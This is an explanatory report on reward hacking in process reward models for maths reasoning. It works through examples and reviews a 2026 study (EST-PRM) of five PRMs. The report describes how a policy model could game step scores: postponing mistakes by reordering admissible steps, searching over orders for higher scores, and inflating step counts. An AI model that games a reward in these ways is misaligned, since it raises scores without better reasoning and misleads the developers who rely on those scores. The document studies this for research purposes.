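# Reward hacking by reordering steps in process reward models

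## How process reward models score a chain of steps

A language model solving a maths problem usually writes a chain of short steps before its answer. A process reward model (PRM) is a second model that reads the chain and scores each step. Developers use the scores to choose among several answers, or to train the model that wrote them, called the policy. Both uses assume that a higher score means better reasoning. Reward hacking by reordering is one way this assumption can fail. The policy puts the same steps in a different order, which raises the score without improving the reasoning.

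### From one score per answer to one score per step

An outcome reward model, the simpler kind of reward model, scores a response as a whole. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines it as a model that takes a question and a full response and outputs the probability that the final answer is correct. Its training data is inexpensive to produce because a program can sample answers and compare them with the known correct ones. But a single score doesn't show where a long chain went wrong, and a chain that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning gets full marks.

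Uesato and colleagues compared outcome feedback with step-by-step feedback on grade-school problems in 2022 and found similar final accuracy. A year later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) made a much stronger case for PRMs, using harder problems and far more human feedback. Lightman and colleagues sampled 1,860 solutions per problem from a fixed model, let the reward model pick one, and checked its answer. Their PRM solved 78.2% of 500 held-out problems from the MATH benchmark this way, well ahead of both an outcome model and a majority vote. The comparison between the two reward models was not quite fair because their training sets differed, but the PRM also did better in a smaller experiment with identical data. Lightman and colleagues attributed the gain to credit assignment, the problem of working out which steps in a chain are responsible for its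 result. Step labels supply this information directly, while a model trained on outcome labels has to infer it.

In symbols, a PRM computes

rᵢ = PRM(q, s₁, …, sᵢ)

where q is the question, s₁ to sᵢ are the steps so far, and rᵢ is the score of step i. The question together with those steps is the prefix. So the score of a step depends on everything above it and on nothing below it. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) describes the usual mechanics: developers insert a marker after each step, and the PRM, itself a language model that reads from left to right, produces a score at each marker without access to later steps.

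Text has no natural boundaries between steps, so developers set them. Lightman and colleagues fine-tuned their generator to put each step on its own line. *CRoS* (2026), which proposes a training reward based on scrambled chains, counts every non-empty line as a step. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) surveys the alternatives, which include merging neighbouring steps and splitting the text according to the model's confidence. These boundaries determine what can be reordered. For example, if each line is a step, two calculations on the same line can only be moved together.

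### Two meanings of a step score

A high score can mean that a step is correct, or that a chain starting this way will probably reach the right answer. These are different quantities because, as Liu and colleagues point out, a logically correct step may not raise the chance of a correct final answer.

Most later work takes the first meaning from PRM800K, the dataset that Lightman and colleagues released. It holds about 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions. Labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral. Their instructions defined a neutral step as correct, easy to verify and appropriate in context, and a positive step as one that also makes progress towards the solution. Even these labels depend partly on the steps that come before, since those steps affect whether a new one is appropriate in context or makes progress.

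How to label the steps after the first mistake is a matter of convention. Lightman and colleagues stop labelling at that point. In *VersaPRM* (2025), Zeng, Zhang and colleagues use a language model to label the steps and discard those after the first mistake. In *AutoPRM* (2024), annotators find the first significant error, and every step after it counts as incorrect. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Weakest Link Tells It All* that no convention is obviously right because later steps inherit the error, so whether any one of them is correct on its own is no longer well defined. They label the prefix instead, since a prefix that contains an error stays wrong however it continues, leaving self-correction aside. If labelling stops at the first error, the PRM gets no training signal for later steps, so its scores there are extrapolations.

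The second meaning goes back to Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, who wanted to do without human labellers. They defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer, and estimated that potential by sampling:

1. Cut the chain after the step.
2. Have another model, the completer, write several continuations through to a final answer. Wang and colleagues used eight.
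3. Compare the answers with the known right one.

A step's soft label is the share of continuations from that step that reach the correct answer. Its hard label is 1 if at least one continuation does and 0 otherwise. If two of eight continuations are correct, the soft label is 0.25 and the hard label is 1, so the hard label is more generous. Math-Shepherd trained its PRM on hard labels because they fitted a standard language-modelling pipeline.

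*Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory* (2024) applies the procedure to a chain that shows how an error affects the scores of later steps. The task gives x = 51,290 and y = 90,718 and asks for 3x, then 2y, then 3x + 2y. The model's chain gives 153,770, then 181,436, then 335,206, and the experimenters sample ten completions after each step. The first value is off by 100 (3 × 51,290 is 153,870), which makes the final total wrong too. The second step is correct, but every completion sampled after it also follows the wrong value of 3x, and will reach the wrong total unless it corrects that value. The second step will therefore tend to get a low score because of the error before it. If the model had calculated 2y first, no error would have come before that step.

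The labels are also noisy. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) illustrates both kinds of error. A bad step gets a high score when the completer corrects it, and a good step gets a low score when the completer makes a mistake afterwards, so the label partly measures the completer. Jia and colleagues also object that the score reflects the success of whatever comes after the step, which makes the actual error hard to find.

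### Turning step scores into one number

To compare whole chains, developers have to reduce the step scores to a single chain score. The rule for doing so is the aggregation. Here are the four common rules, with invented step scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8:

| Rule | Chain score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | average of the step scores | 0.77 |
| Minimum | the lowest step score | 0.6 |
| Last step | the score of the final step | 0.8 |
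| Sum | total of the step scores | 2.3 |

The minimum step score suits a model that judges whether each step is correct, since one wrong step is enough to spoil a chain. The last step's score suits a model that estimates the probability of success, since that estimate takes the whole chain into account. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) accordingly uses the minimum for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which locates the first error, and the last score for Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, which estimates the probability of success. Wang and colleagues, however, use the minimum even though their labels estimate the probability of success.

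Lightman and colleagues got their best results from the product of the step scores, which they read as the probability that every step is correct. Ranking chains by a product of probabilities is the same as ranking them by the sum of the logarithms, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, defines the process reward as such a logarithm. The plain sum of the scores matters mostly in reinforcement learning, where the rewards along a chain add up. The mean and the sum always rank chains the same way when the number of steps is fixed, but they can rank them differently when steps are added.

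### Where the scores go, and how they fail

The simplest use of chain scores is best-of-N, which samples N chains and keeps the one with the highest score. A variant, weighted majority voting, adds up the chain scores for each distinct final answer and returns the answer with the largest total. Search uses scores while the chains are still being generated. In the beam search that Zeng and colleagues describe, the program samples N first steps, keeps the N/M with the highest scores, samples M continuations of each, and repeats until the chains are complete. A low score on an early step can therefore end a chain before its later steps are generated.

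In reinforcement learning, the scores change the policy itself. Wang and colleagues used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and gave a reward after every step instead of once at the end of the response. Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, rose from 77.9% to 84.1%, compared with 81.8% when they used an outcome reward. These 2023 results on small models show that step rewards can help, but don't settle whether they are better in general. Liu and colleagues conclude that PRMs have a clearer advantage in selection and search than in reinforcement learning, where outcome rewards can do better.

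Reward hacking occurs when optimisation raises the reward without improving what the reward stands for. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) describes the reward from a learned model as at best a proxy objective. If a process reward model (PRM) has a systematic quirk, chains that fit the quirk score higher, and training makes the policy produce more of them. *VeriGate* (2026) describes this as a known weakness of policies optimised directly on PRM scores, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a PRM which rewards plausible-looking steps may teach a policy to sound correct while it becomes less reliable. Reward hacking does not require intent or, strictly, training, since a best-of-N search over enough samples will also turn up chains whose scores are too high.

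### What a reordering is

The quirk at issue here is sensitivity to order. Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, who tested how five PRMs respond to rearranged chains, illustrate it with a very short example:

- s₁: First, a = 2·3 = 6.
- s₂: Independently, b = 5 − 1 = 4.
- s₃: Then a + b = 10.

The third step uses the results of the first two, which do not depend on each other. A dependency graph records these relations with two arrows, from s₁ to s₃ and from s₂ to s₃. A reordering is admissible if every step still comes after the steps it depends on. Of the six possible orders, only the original and the one that swaps s₁ and s₂ are admissible. Moving s₃ to the front, for example, is not admissible because the chain would add a and b before either has a value.

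Shihab and colleagues build their graphs by tracking variables and definitions, so that a step that defines x cannot move below a step that uses it. This works well for algebra, but presumably less well where one step depends on another through a phrase such as "by the same argument", which leaves no variable to track. *CRoS*, by contrast, scrambles chains to disrupt their order, not to preserve validity. It draws random permutations and keeps those that differ enough from the original order, as measured by Kendall's rank correlation.

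A good scorer should ignore admissible reorderings. Shihab and colleagues call a PRM position-invariant if its chain score S satisfies

S(q, s_π(1), …, s_π(k)) = S(q, s₁, …, s_k)

for every permutation π that respects the dependencies. The condition applies to the chain score. Individual step scores may move, so long as the total does not.

A good scorer should also penalise inadmissible reorderings. Jia and colleagues count a step as erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow from the preceding context, so "a + b = 10" is an error at the top of the chain, where nothing before it supports it. A scorer that ignored the order of the steps would miss this error, while one that marked down every unfamiliar order would also penalise admissible reorderings.

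Penalising inadmissible step orders is hard to reconcile with treating a step score as the probability of success. Suppose a chain opens with "a + b = 10", and 10 is the right answer. A completer that starts from that line will very likely finish with 10. A process reward model (PRM) that estimates the probability of success should therefore give the line a high score, even though it is worthless as reasoning. A PRM that judges correctness can be required to penalise inadmissible orders, but for one that estimates success, the penalty has to come from somewhere else.

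Reordering differs from other ways of raising a score without improving the reasoning. Step inflation adds redundant steps, such as a line that restates the value of *a*. Other manipulations delete steps or reword them, such as by putting "clearly" in front of a calculation. All of these change the text that the PRM scores, and adding or deleting steps also changes how many scores are aggregated. A pure reordering changes neither the wording nor the number of steps, so if the chain score changes while the answer stays as correct as before, only the order can have caused the change. In the strict sense, order manipulation means raising the reward only by reordering steps.

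Even the three-step example does not fully isolate the effect of order. After the swap, the chain opens with "Independently, b = 5 − 1 = 4" and continues with "First, a = 2·3 = 6". The mathematics is still correct, but the step that begins with "First" now comes second. If a PRM gives the swapped chain a lower score, the cause may be the misplaced word rather than the order of the calculations. Fixing the word would mean rewording the step as well as moving it.

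## When changing the order changes the reward

Reordering the steps of a chain can change its score in two ways. The aggregation rule may give some positions more weight than others, or the process reward model (PRM) may score a step differently because different steps now come before it. The worked examples below isolate each effect, using scores invented for this report.

### When step scores ignore the earlier steps

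If a step gets the same score wherever it appears in a chain, reordering the steps only reorders their scores. The chain's reward then stays the same under any rule that treats all positions alike, such as the sum, mean, minimum, product or geometric mean (the k-th root of the product of k scores). *Grounding the Score* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) uses the geometric mean to rank answers to visual reasoning problems.

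These rules can still disagree about which chain is best. In *StrictPRMBench*, Zheng (2026) kept the candidate answers and their step scores fixed and changed only the rule. With a Qwen PRM, the product and the geometric mean picked different chains on 216 of 500 MATH-500 questions but got almost the same number right (372 and 369). The two rules also respond differently to length. In a test of deletion rather than reordering, Zheng added a copy of one chain with a step missing to each pool of 32 candidates. This changed the product's selection more often than the geometric mean's, by an average of 9.6 percentage points across seven PRMs and two benchmarks.

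Last-step scoring depends on the order of the steps, but the dependencies between steps limit which one can come last. The final step usually combines earlier results, as "a + b = 10" does in the three-step example, so it has to stay at the end. A chain can end on a different step only if it contains another step that no other step uses, such as a check or a remark. If the answer scores 0.6 and the remark 0.9, ending on the remark raises the chain score from 0.6 to 0.9. This matters because last-step scoring is one of the usual choices, along with the product and the minimum (*Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, 2026). *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) recommends it for PRMs that learn from sampled completions, for which it clearly beat the other two.

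Order can also matter before a chain is complete. The beam search that Zeng and colleagues describe ranks unfinished chains by the score of their latest step. For example, a solution with two independent steps that score 0.9 and 0.6 might compete with chains whose first steps score 0.8. The search will keep the solution after the first step if the 0.9 step comes first but may drop it if the 0.6 step does, even though the finished chain would have the same mean score in either order.

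Discounting is a more familiar source of order effects. Reinforcement learning often multiplies each later reward by another factor γ, slightly below 1, so that early rewards count for more:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Take three independent steps with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and a discount of γ = 0.9:

- **Falling order:** 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.81 × 0.3 = 1.683
- **Rising order:** 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.81 × 0.9 = 1.569

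The total reward is 7% higher when the strongest step comes first. The middle step contributes 0.54 in either order, so the difference comes entirely from swapping the first and last steps. That difference is 0.6 × (1 − γ²), which falls to 0.012 at γ = 0.99 and to zero at γ = 1.

Some designers want the reward to depend on the path. *World Potential Model* (2026) multiplies the ordinary discount by a second parameter, ρ, which ranges from 0 to 1. When ρ is strictly between 0 and 1, the return gives explicit weight to the intermediate stages of a run, with more weight on nearer stages than on distant ones. This is meant to distinguish runs that reach the same end by different paths. It is reasonable if the path is evidence of quality, but an admissible reordering changes the path without changing the quality.

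Other rules favour the end of the chain. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *P2S*, train a small language model to answer reading-comprehension and medical questions without a separate PRM. They cut each chain into segments of equal size. A segment's score measures how much the chain so far raises the model's own probability of writing the rest of a reference solution, except that the last segment gets the log probability of the correct answer. A weighted mean combines the scores:

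R = (w₁r₁ + … + wₘrₘ) / (w₁ + … + wₘ)

The weights follow a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, so later segments count more. Zhong and colleagues want to give the model a "grace period" to explore the problem and correct early missteps. In their own test, replacing the weighting with a plain average lowered accuracy on the reading benchmark DROP from 70.7% to 68.0%.

The same weights give a higher reward when strong steps come late. The standard sigmoid gives weights of 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95 to the first three positions. With these weights, the scores 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 average 0.63 in rising order and 0.57 in falling order, whereas the discounted sum is higher in falling order. From the fifth position on, the weights are within 1% of each other, so almost all of the gain comes from keeping strong steps out of the first few positions.

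P2S gives a model less opportunity to gain reward by reordering steps than the arithmetic implies. Moving a sentence can shift the segment boundaries after it, so segments have no fixed content, and each segment's score depends on the prefix. P2S also uses the process reward only when none of the sampled answers to a question is correct, so order could affect only the comparison among wrong answers.

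Position weights also appear in work on agents. *AdaRubric* (2026), a method for evaluating agents, has a setting λ that makes the last step count e^λ times as much as the first. *RISK* (2025), which trains agents to operate graphical interfaces, also gives later steps more weight, and reports that performance drops if the weighting is too extreme. *GeoLaux* (2025), a geometry benchmark, instead gives earlier steps more weight, on the reasoning that a model that makes its mistake later is better at long problems. The score is highest when the best steps are in the most heavily weighted positions, and the dependencies between steps determine how close an admissible order can come to that arrangement.

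### When step scores depend on the earlier steps

The reasoning behind GeoLaux is incomplete, because a mistake can also come later if the model does the unrelated steps first. This matters more when step scores depend on the prefix, as in actual PRMs.

Take a chain of ten steps with one wrong step. The PRM gives 0.9 to every step before the mistake, and 0.2 to the mistake and every step after it. If the mistake is at step 3, the mean score is

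(2 × 0.9 + 8 × 0.2) / 10 = 0.34

Now suppose that five of the seven later steps are correct and make no use of the wrong result. An admissible reordering can move them ahead of the mistake, which then falls at step 8:

(7 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.2) / 10 = 0.69

The mean has doubled, but the chain contains the same ten steps and reaches the same wrong answer. The five steps that moved scored 0.2 each when they came after the mistake and 0.9 each when they came before it. Here is the same example under other rules:

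| Rule | Mistake at step 3 | Mistake at step 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| Plain sum | 3.4 | 6.9 |
| Discounted sum (γ = 0.9) | 2.63 | 4.95 |
| Geometric mean | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Minimum | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Last step | 0.2 | 0.2 |

In best-of-N selection, a change of this size can decide which chain is selected. Suppose the competing chain is correct but scores only 0.65 at every step. Under the mean, the correct chain beats the wrong chain in its original order but loses to the reordered version. Under the minimum or the last step, the correct chain wins both times.

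That seems to count strongly against the mean, but the mean does well on ordinary chains. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) compared four rules for picking answers and found the mean slightly ahead of the minimum. It still adopted the minimum, on the grounds that one error invalidates a proof. Tests on chains in their original order can't show how the two rules differ when steps are rearranged.

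The high-then-low pattern is already present in the prefix labels that Jia and colleagues use for training, so it is not a malfunction. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) shows the pattern in two example chains, where its PRM's score drops at the first error and stays low. The pattern isn't universal, since a competing PRM in the same comparison can give high scores even after a fatal error.

A PRM that learned such labels perfectly would give 1 to each step before the first mistake and 0 to the rest. Its mean score would be the share of steps before the mistake, which is 0.2 in the original order above and 0.7 in the new one. A more accurate PRM would therefore not remove the incentive to reorder steps, because the incentive comes from averaging scores in which one mistake also lowers the score of every later step.

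Some training methods reward this share of steps directly. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes one by Chen and colleagues, in which a wrong answer earns more reward the larger the share of its steps before the first mistake. It also describes a method by Zou and colleagues that adds the mean PRM score to a reward for the correct answer. Reordering steps can't make a wrong answer right, but it can still raise the answer's reward under this method. Liu and colleagues implement the method with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same question and divides the differences in reward by their standard deviation. If every sampled answer is wrong, their rewards differ only because of their PRM scores, and the division cancels the weight given to those scores. A wrong chain that postpones its mistake therefore gains as much over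 the others with a PRM weight of 1% as with 50%.

VPPO uses the PRM only to find the first mistake, and gives extra reward to the correct steps before it. It treats the first step that scores below 0.8 as the mistake. This cutoff can magnify small order effects. For example, a correct second step might score 0.82 in one order and be rewarded, but score 0.78 in another, which would end the rewarded part of the chain after step 1.

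In 3,000 wrong answers, Liu and colleagues found that 88% contained at least one correct step before the first mistake. This correct part made up 34% of the chain on average, so about two thirds of a typical wrong chain comes at or after the mistake. Later steps can be moved ahead of the mistake to postpone it only if they are correct and don't depend on it, and it is unknown how many meet those conditions. The reward hacking that appeared in these experiments was step inflation, not reordering.

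### Choosing an order before the mistake happens

The postponed-error example starts from a finished chain, but a policy writes its chain from beginning to end and usually has to choose the order of steps before it is clear whether a difficult one will go wrong. Whether leaving difficult steps until late increases the reward then depends on what the PRM's scores mean.

Suppose a policy gets one hard step right half the time and makes no other mistakes of its own. The chain has ten steps, and the answer is correct only if the hard step is. Compare two perfect PRMs. One scores whether the chain is correct so far, so it gives 1 until a mistake occurs and 0 from then on. The other estimates the probability of success, so it gives 0.5 before the hard step, and 1 or 0 from that step onward. The mean chain scores are:

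| What the PRM scores | Hard step in third place | Hard step in eighth place |
|---|---|---|
| Correct so far: right chain | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Correct so far: wrong chain | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Correct so far: average | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Probability of success: right chain | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Probability of success: wrong chain | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Probability of success: average | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If the scores represent correctness so far, doing the hard step late raises the average reward from 0.60 to 0.85 while accuracy stays at one half. The gain comes entirely from reordering, and a policy could in principle learn a general habit of doing the safe steps first.

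If the scores are accurate probabilities of success, delaying the hard step doesn't change the average reward, because the scores already account for the chance that the step will fail. But the gap between right and wrong chains shrinks from 0.8 to 0.3 under either PRM. This makes best-of-N selection less reliable even when the average reward stays the same, because less noise is needed to rank a wrong chain first.

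The protection is also fragile because it requires the probabilities to match the current policy. A PRM trained on another model's completions estimates that model's chance of finishing correctly. If it overestimates the policy's chance of getting the hard step right, the scores before that step are too high, and delaying the step increases the reward again.

### What position invariance requires

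Position invariance means that no admissible reordering changes the chain score. It holds whenever each step's score does not depend on the prefix and the rule treats all positions alike. It can also hold when the step scores change but the changes cancel out. Position invariance depends on both the PRM and the rule. For example, the PRM in the postponed-error example is position-invariant under the minimum but not under the mean.

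The minimum and the last step's score stayed the same in that example partly because it uses a simple PRM that responds only to the mistake. An actual PRM might give a correct step 0.7 when it directly follows the step that motivates it and 0.5 elsewhere. If that step has the lowest score in the chain, the minimum changes with the order. The last step's score can also change, even if that step stays in place, because the PRM reads everything before it. When step scores depend on the prefix, no aggregation rule guarantees that reordering leaves the reward unchanged.

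One advantage of the mean for testing is that it weights all positions equally, so after a pure reordering, the change in the mean is the average change in the step scores. If the mean changes, the PRM must have scored at least one step differently because of what came before it. Shihab and colleagues use the mean for all five of their PRMs, so their position results measure sensitivity to the prefix rather than an effect of the aggregation rule.

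A PRM can satisfy position invariance without providing a good reward, for example by giving every chain the same score. Knowing that a PRM violates the condition is also not very informative, since a reward change of 0.001 violates it just as a change of 0.35 does. The risk of reward hacking depends on how large the changes are, whether their direction is predictable, and how many orders there are to choose from.

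### Searching for the best order

The number of admissible orders depends on the dependency graph. Take chains of ten steps in which the final step combines the results of all the others:

| How the first nine steps depend on each other | Admissible orders |
|---|---|
| A single line, where each step uses the one before | 1 |
| Two separate lines of four and five steps | 126 |
| Three separate lines of three steps | 1,680 |
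| No dependencies | 362,880 |

Chains of the same length can therefore have only one valid order or far more than anyone would score. Shihab and colleagues likewise observe that tight dependencies leave fewer valid permutations.

Choosing among orders can raise the reward even if the PRM has no consistent preference about order. Suppose each admissible order shifts the chain score by a random amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05. Picking one order blindly gains nothing on average, but scoring several and keeping the best raises the expected score, because the highest of several random draws tends to lie above the average. If the shifts are independent and normally distributed, the expected gain is 0.028 for the best of two orders, 0.077 for the best of ten and 0.125 for the best of a hundred. With ten orders, a chain that would otherwise score 0.60 reaches about 0.68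 on average, a 13% increase with no improvement in the reasoning.

These figures are somewhat high. Two orders that differ by one late swap share most of their prefixes, so their scores will probably be correlated. If every pair of shifts has a correlation of 0.75, the gains are half as large. The gains also grow slowly, with the first ten orders adding more than the next ninety, so a few attempts achieve much of the gain that random variation can produce.

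The gain from reordering varies between chains. A strictly sequential solution has only one admissible order and gains nothing from the search, while a solution with many independent parts may have hundreds, from which the search can pick the highest-scoring one. A system that searched over orders before comparing answers would therefore favour loosely connected solutions regardless of their quality. Without any selection, random shifts do not change the average score and only weaken the relation between score and correctness. A theorem by Shihab and colleagues covers this case.

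Random variation of this kind helps a search more than it helps training. A search scores the actual chains and keeps the one with the highest score, so it doesn't matter why one order scored higher. A policy has to apply what it learned to new problems, and it can't learn a useful order if reversing two steps raises the score on one problem and lowers it on the next. It can learn to exploit only an order preference that is fairly stable across problems, such as the higher score that chains with late mistakes get when step rewards are averaged.

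Even then, the policy has to produce the higher-scoring order often enough for training to reinforce it, and the gain has to stand out from the larger reward differences caused by the steps' content. Arithmetic can't show whether actual PRMs have order preferences that strong and stable, or whether policies learn to exploit them. Answering the first question requires measurements on real chains, and answering the second requires a training run in which only step order can raise the reward.

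## A controlled test of reordering on five reward models

Shihab and colleagues made the first of these measurements in *EST-PRM*, a preprint from June 2026. They took finished solutions to maths problems, changed the order of the steps and compared the scores before and after. For two of the five PRMs they tested, the scores predicted correctness much less well after reordering. The other three lost less predictive value, although the scores from one of them had barely predicted correctness to begin with. No other controlled experiment on reordering that respects the dependencies between steps has turned up, so the reliability of these results matters.

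### How the experiment worked

The experiment used 1,000 problems and 5,000 chains, with 2,000 chains each for MATH-500 and GSM8K and 1,000 for PRMBench, a benchmark for testing PRMs. Half the chains contained a deliberate mistake. To create them, Shihab and colleagues prompted a language model to change exactly one step near the middle of a chain, for example by flipping a sign. The later steps had to follow from the mistake and lead to a wrong answer. The model also had to keep the style and tone of the original, so that a PRM couldn't detect the wrong chains by their writing. Shihab and colleagues then discarded chains that were invalid or that their program couldn't parse, leaving 4,687.

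They then built a dependency graph for each chain by tracking variables and definitions, and reordered the steps in one of three ways:

- reversing the steps, as far as the graph allows
- moving the step with the highest PRM score towards the front
- moving the step with the highest PRM score towards the back

Two of these strategies use the PRM's own scores to choose which step to move, but none searches for the order with the highest chain score. Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that their manipulations are deliberately simple and that an adaptive attacker might do more damage. The main results give a single figure per PRM for all three strategies, so if a PRM rewards strong steps at the front and penalises them at the back, the two effects partly cancel.

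Expert annotators checked 500 chains without knowing the type of change or the PRM's scores. They judged whether the final answer was unchanged and whether the change introduced a new mathematical error, such as using a variable before defining it. They found 11.3% of the reorderings invalid, a higher rate than for the study's other manipulations. Shihab and colleagues attribute this to the dependency constraint, since tightly linked chains have few valid permutations. But this should lead to fewer reorderings, not more invalid ones. It seems more likely that the program misses some dependencies, such as those expressed by a phrase instead of a variable.

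Shihab and colleagues removed the chains that a majority of annotators rejected, but the annotators never saw about nine tenths of the benchmark. If the unchecked reorderings were invalid at the same rate as the checked ones, roughly 470 of them would be invalid. A good PRM should give these lower scores, so part of any fall in the correlation between score and correctness could be a proper response to invalid reasoning. But invalid reorderings can't explain all of the score increases. Reordering raised the Math-Shepherd score of 32.8% of chains by more than a tenth. Even if every invalid reordering were among them, about 21.5% of chains would be valid reorderings whose scores rose by that much.

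### What happened to the scores

The study has two main measures. Correlation collapse is the fall in the correlation between a chain's score and its correctness. A correlation of 1 means the score tracks correctness perfectly, and 0 means the two are unrelated. The score-inflation rate is the share of chains whose score rises by more than 10% of its original value. As a control, Shihab and colleagues also prompted Llama-3-8B, a general chat model, to act as a critic that gives a chain 1 if every step is correct and 0 otherwise.

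| Model | Correlation before | Correlation after | Fall | Score-inflation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | 0.229 | 0.152 | 32.8% |
| Skywork | 0.412 | 0.297 | 0.115 | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek | 0.395 | 0.346 | 0.049 | 15.1% |
| Qwen | 0.434 | 0.399 | 0.035 | 21.5% |
| RLHFlow | 0.100 | 0.114 | −0.014 | 1.4% |
| Llama critic | 0.340 | 0.326 | 0.014 | not given |

Math-Shepherd lost 40% of its correlation and the Skywork PRM 28%, compared with 8% for Qwen. The Skywork PRM was the second-best model on the original chains, but after reordering it did worse than the critic, which had started well behind it. Qwen came first both times. RLHFlow's correlation rose slightly, but it started so low that the rise is weak evidence of robustness.

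These correlations are easier to interpret as the chance that a random correct chain outscores a random corrupted one, which would be 50% if the scores were random. If half the chains are correct and the scores of correct and corrupted chains follow bell curves of equal width, Math-Shepherd's correlation of 0.381 corresponds to a 72% chance. This falls to 63% for the reordered chains. The chance falls from 74% to 67% for the Skywork PRM and from 75% to 73% for Qwen. So reordering makes Math-Shepherd distinctly worse at a task it wasn't especially good at, but barely affects Qwen.

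The 95% confidence intervals are fairly wide, at ±0.038 for Math-Shepherd's fall and ±0.029 for Skywork's, so either could have fallen further than the other. Both clearly fell further than Qwen, whose interval is ±0.011. There are about five chains per problem, and chains for the same problem are not independent. Unless Shihab and colleagues allowed for this when they resampled the data, their intervals are too narrow.

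Reordering also had a somewhat larger effect on harder problems. Math-Shepherd's correlation fell by 0.138 on GSM8K, less than it fell overall, and Shihab and colleagues found reordering particularly effective on MATH-500. They attribute this to the longer solutions in MATH-500, which allow more valid orderings. That is plausible, but harder problems also differ in other ways. Comparing chains that have many valid orderings with chains that have few, within one dataset, would give better evidence.

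Step inflation, which adds restatements such as a summary of progress so far, produced a different pattern:

| PRM | Fall from reordering | Fall from step inflation | Inflation rate, reordering | Inflation rate, step inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.152 | 0.128 | 32.8% | 22.4% |
| Skywork | 0.115 | 0.048 | 30.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek | 0.049 | 0.093 | 15.1% | 38.8% |
| Qwen | 0.035 | 0.089 | 21.5% | 47.6% |
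| RLHFlow | −0.014 | −0.059 | 1.4% | 1.9% |

Shihab and colleagues conclude that Math-Shepherd and Skywork are weakest against reordering, while Qwen and DeepSeek are weakest against added steps. The evidence is good for Skywork, and a developer who tested only for padding would have underestimated the problem with that PRM. For Math-Shepherd, the inflation rates differ clearly, but the intervals around the two drops in correlation overlap, so order may not be its main weakness by that measure.

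### What the inflation rate leaves out

Reordering inflated the scores of 32.8% of chains under Math-Shepherd but raised the mean score by only 0.021. Suppose a typical chain scores 0.6, so that it must gain more than 0.06 to count as inflated. If 32.8% of chains gained exactly 0.06 and the rest stayed the same, the mean would rise by 0.020. If the inflated chains gained clearly more than that, the other chains must have lost reward on average. Reordering was therefore an unreliable way to gain reward. That unreliability offers less protection in best-of-N selection, where a system can score several orders and keep only the highest-scoring ones.

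The threshold is also easier to reach from a low score, because it is relative. A rise from 0.30 to 0.34 counts as inflation, while a rise from 0.80 to 0.87 doesn't. A chain that starts above 0.91 can't count, since scores stop at 1. Corrupted chains tend to have lower scores, so they will cross the threshold more easily even if reordering raises every score by the same amount. For the same reason, the rates are hard to compare between PRMs that use different parts of the scale. RLHFlow's 1.4% could reflect stable scores, or scores so close to the top that few chains had room to rise.

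This may also be why Qwen has a smaller fall in correlation than DeepSeek but a higher inflation rate. A PRM can raise many scores without losing much correlation if it raises correct and incorrect chains alike. A uniform rise would have little effect on best-of-N selection if every candidate were reordered, but a reinforcement learning policy could still gain the extra reward.

### Is the effect just noise?

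Shihab and colleagues offer a theorem to explain the fall in correlation. It treats reordering as adding a random amount to each chain's score, unrelated to whether the chain is correct. Write S for the original score, Y for correctness and N for the added noise, and assume that N is also unrelated to S. The noise doesn't change the covariance between score and correctness, but it spreads the scores out. The correlation therefore falls from ρ to

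ρ′ = ρ / √(1 + (σ_N / σ_S)²)

where σ_S is the standard deviation of the original scores and σ_N that of the noise. Solving for the noise gives

σ_N / σ_S = √((ρ / ρ′)² − 1)

For Math-Shepherd, ρ is 0.381 and ρ′ is 0.229, which gives a ratio of 1.33. If the theorem's assumptions hold, the score shifts caused by reordering have a standard deviation a third larger than that of the original scores, whose spread includes all the differences between good and bad chains. The ratio is 0.96 for the Skywork PRM, 0.55 for DeepSeek and 0.43 for Qwen. RLHFlow's correlation went up, which this kind of noise could cause only by chance in the sample.

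A ratio of 1.33 is very large for a change that leaves the wording of every step intact, though it is possible. The reordered scores would be 1.66 times as spread out as the originals. Scores between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5, so the original standard deviation would have to be at most 0.30. But noise on a bounded scale can't be fully independent of the score, because a chain at 0.95 has far more room to fall than to rise, and the reverse is true of a chain at 0.10. Since correct chains tend to score higher, the noise would probably be related to correctness as well.

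The paper's description of the Math-Shepherd scores is more direct evidence against pure noise. Before reordering, correct and corrupted chains form two well-separated groups. Afterwards, the corrupted chains score higher, the correct chains score roughly the same, and the groups begin to overlap. The theorem does not predict this pattern, although Shihab and colleagues write that it does. Noise unrelated to correctness would move both groups by the same average amount and widen both. With a noise ratio of 1.33, the scores of the correct chains, taken alone, should become about 1.75 times as spread out. If only the corrupted chains move up, the gap between the groups narrows and the covariance falls, but the theorem requires the covariance to stay fixed.

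The description of the original scores is also hard to reconcile with the baseline correlation. If the groups are equal in size and their scores are bell-shaped, a correlation of 0.381 means the two distributions overlap by about two thirds. The groups could still have distinct peaks if many chains scored far from their own group's peak, but "well-separated" would be a generous description.

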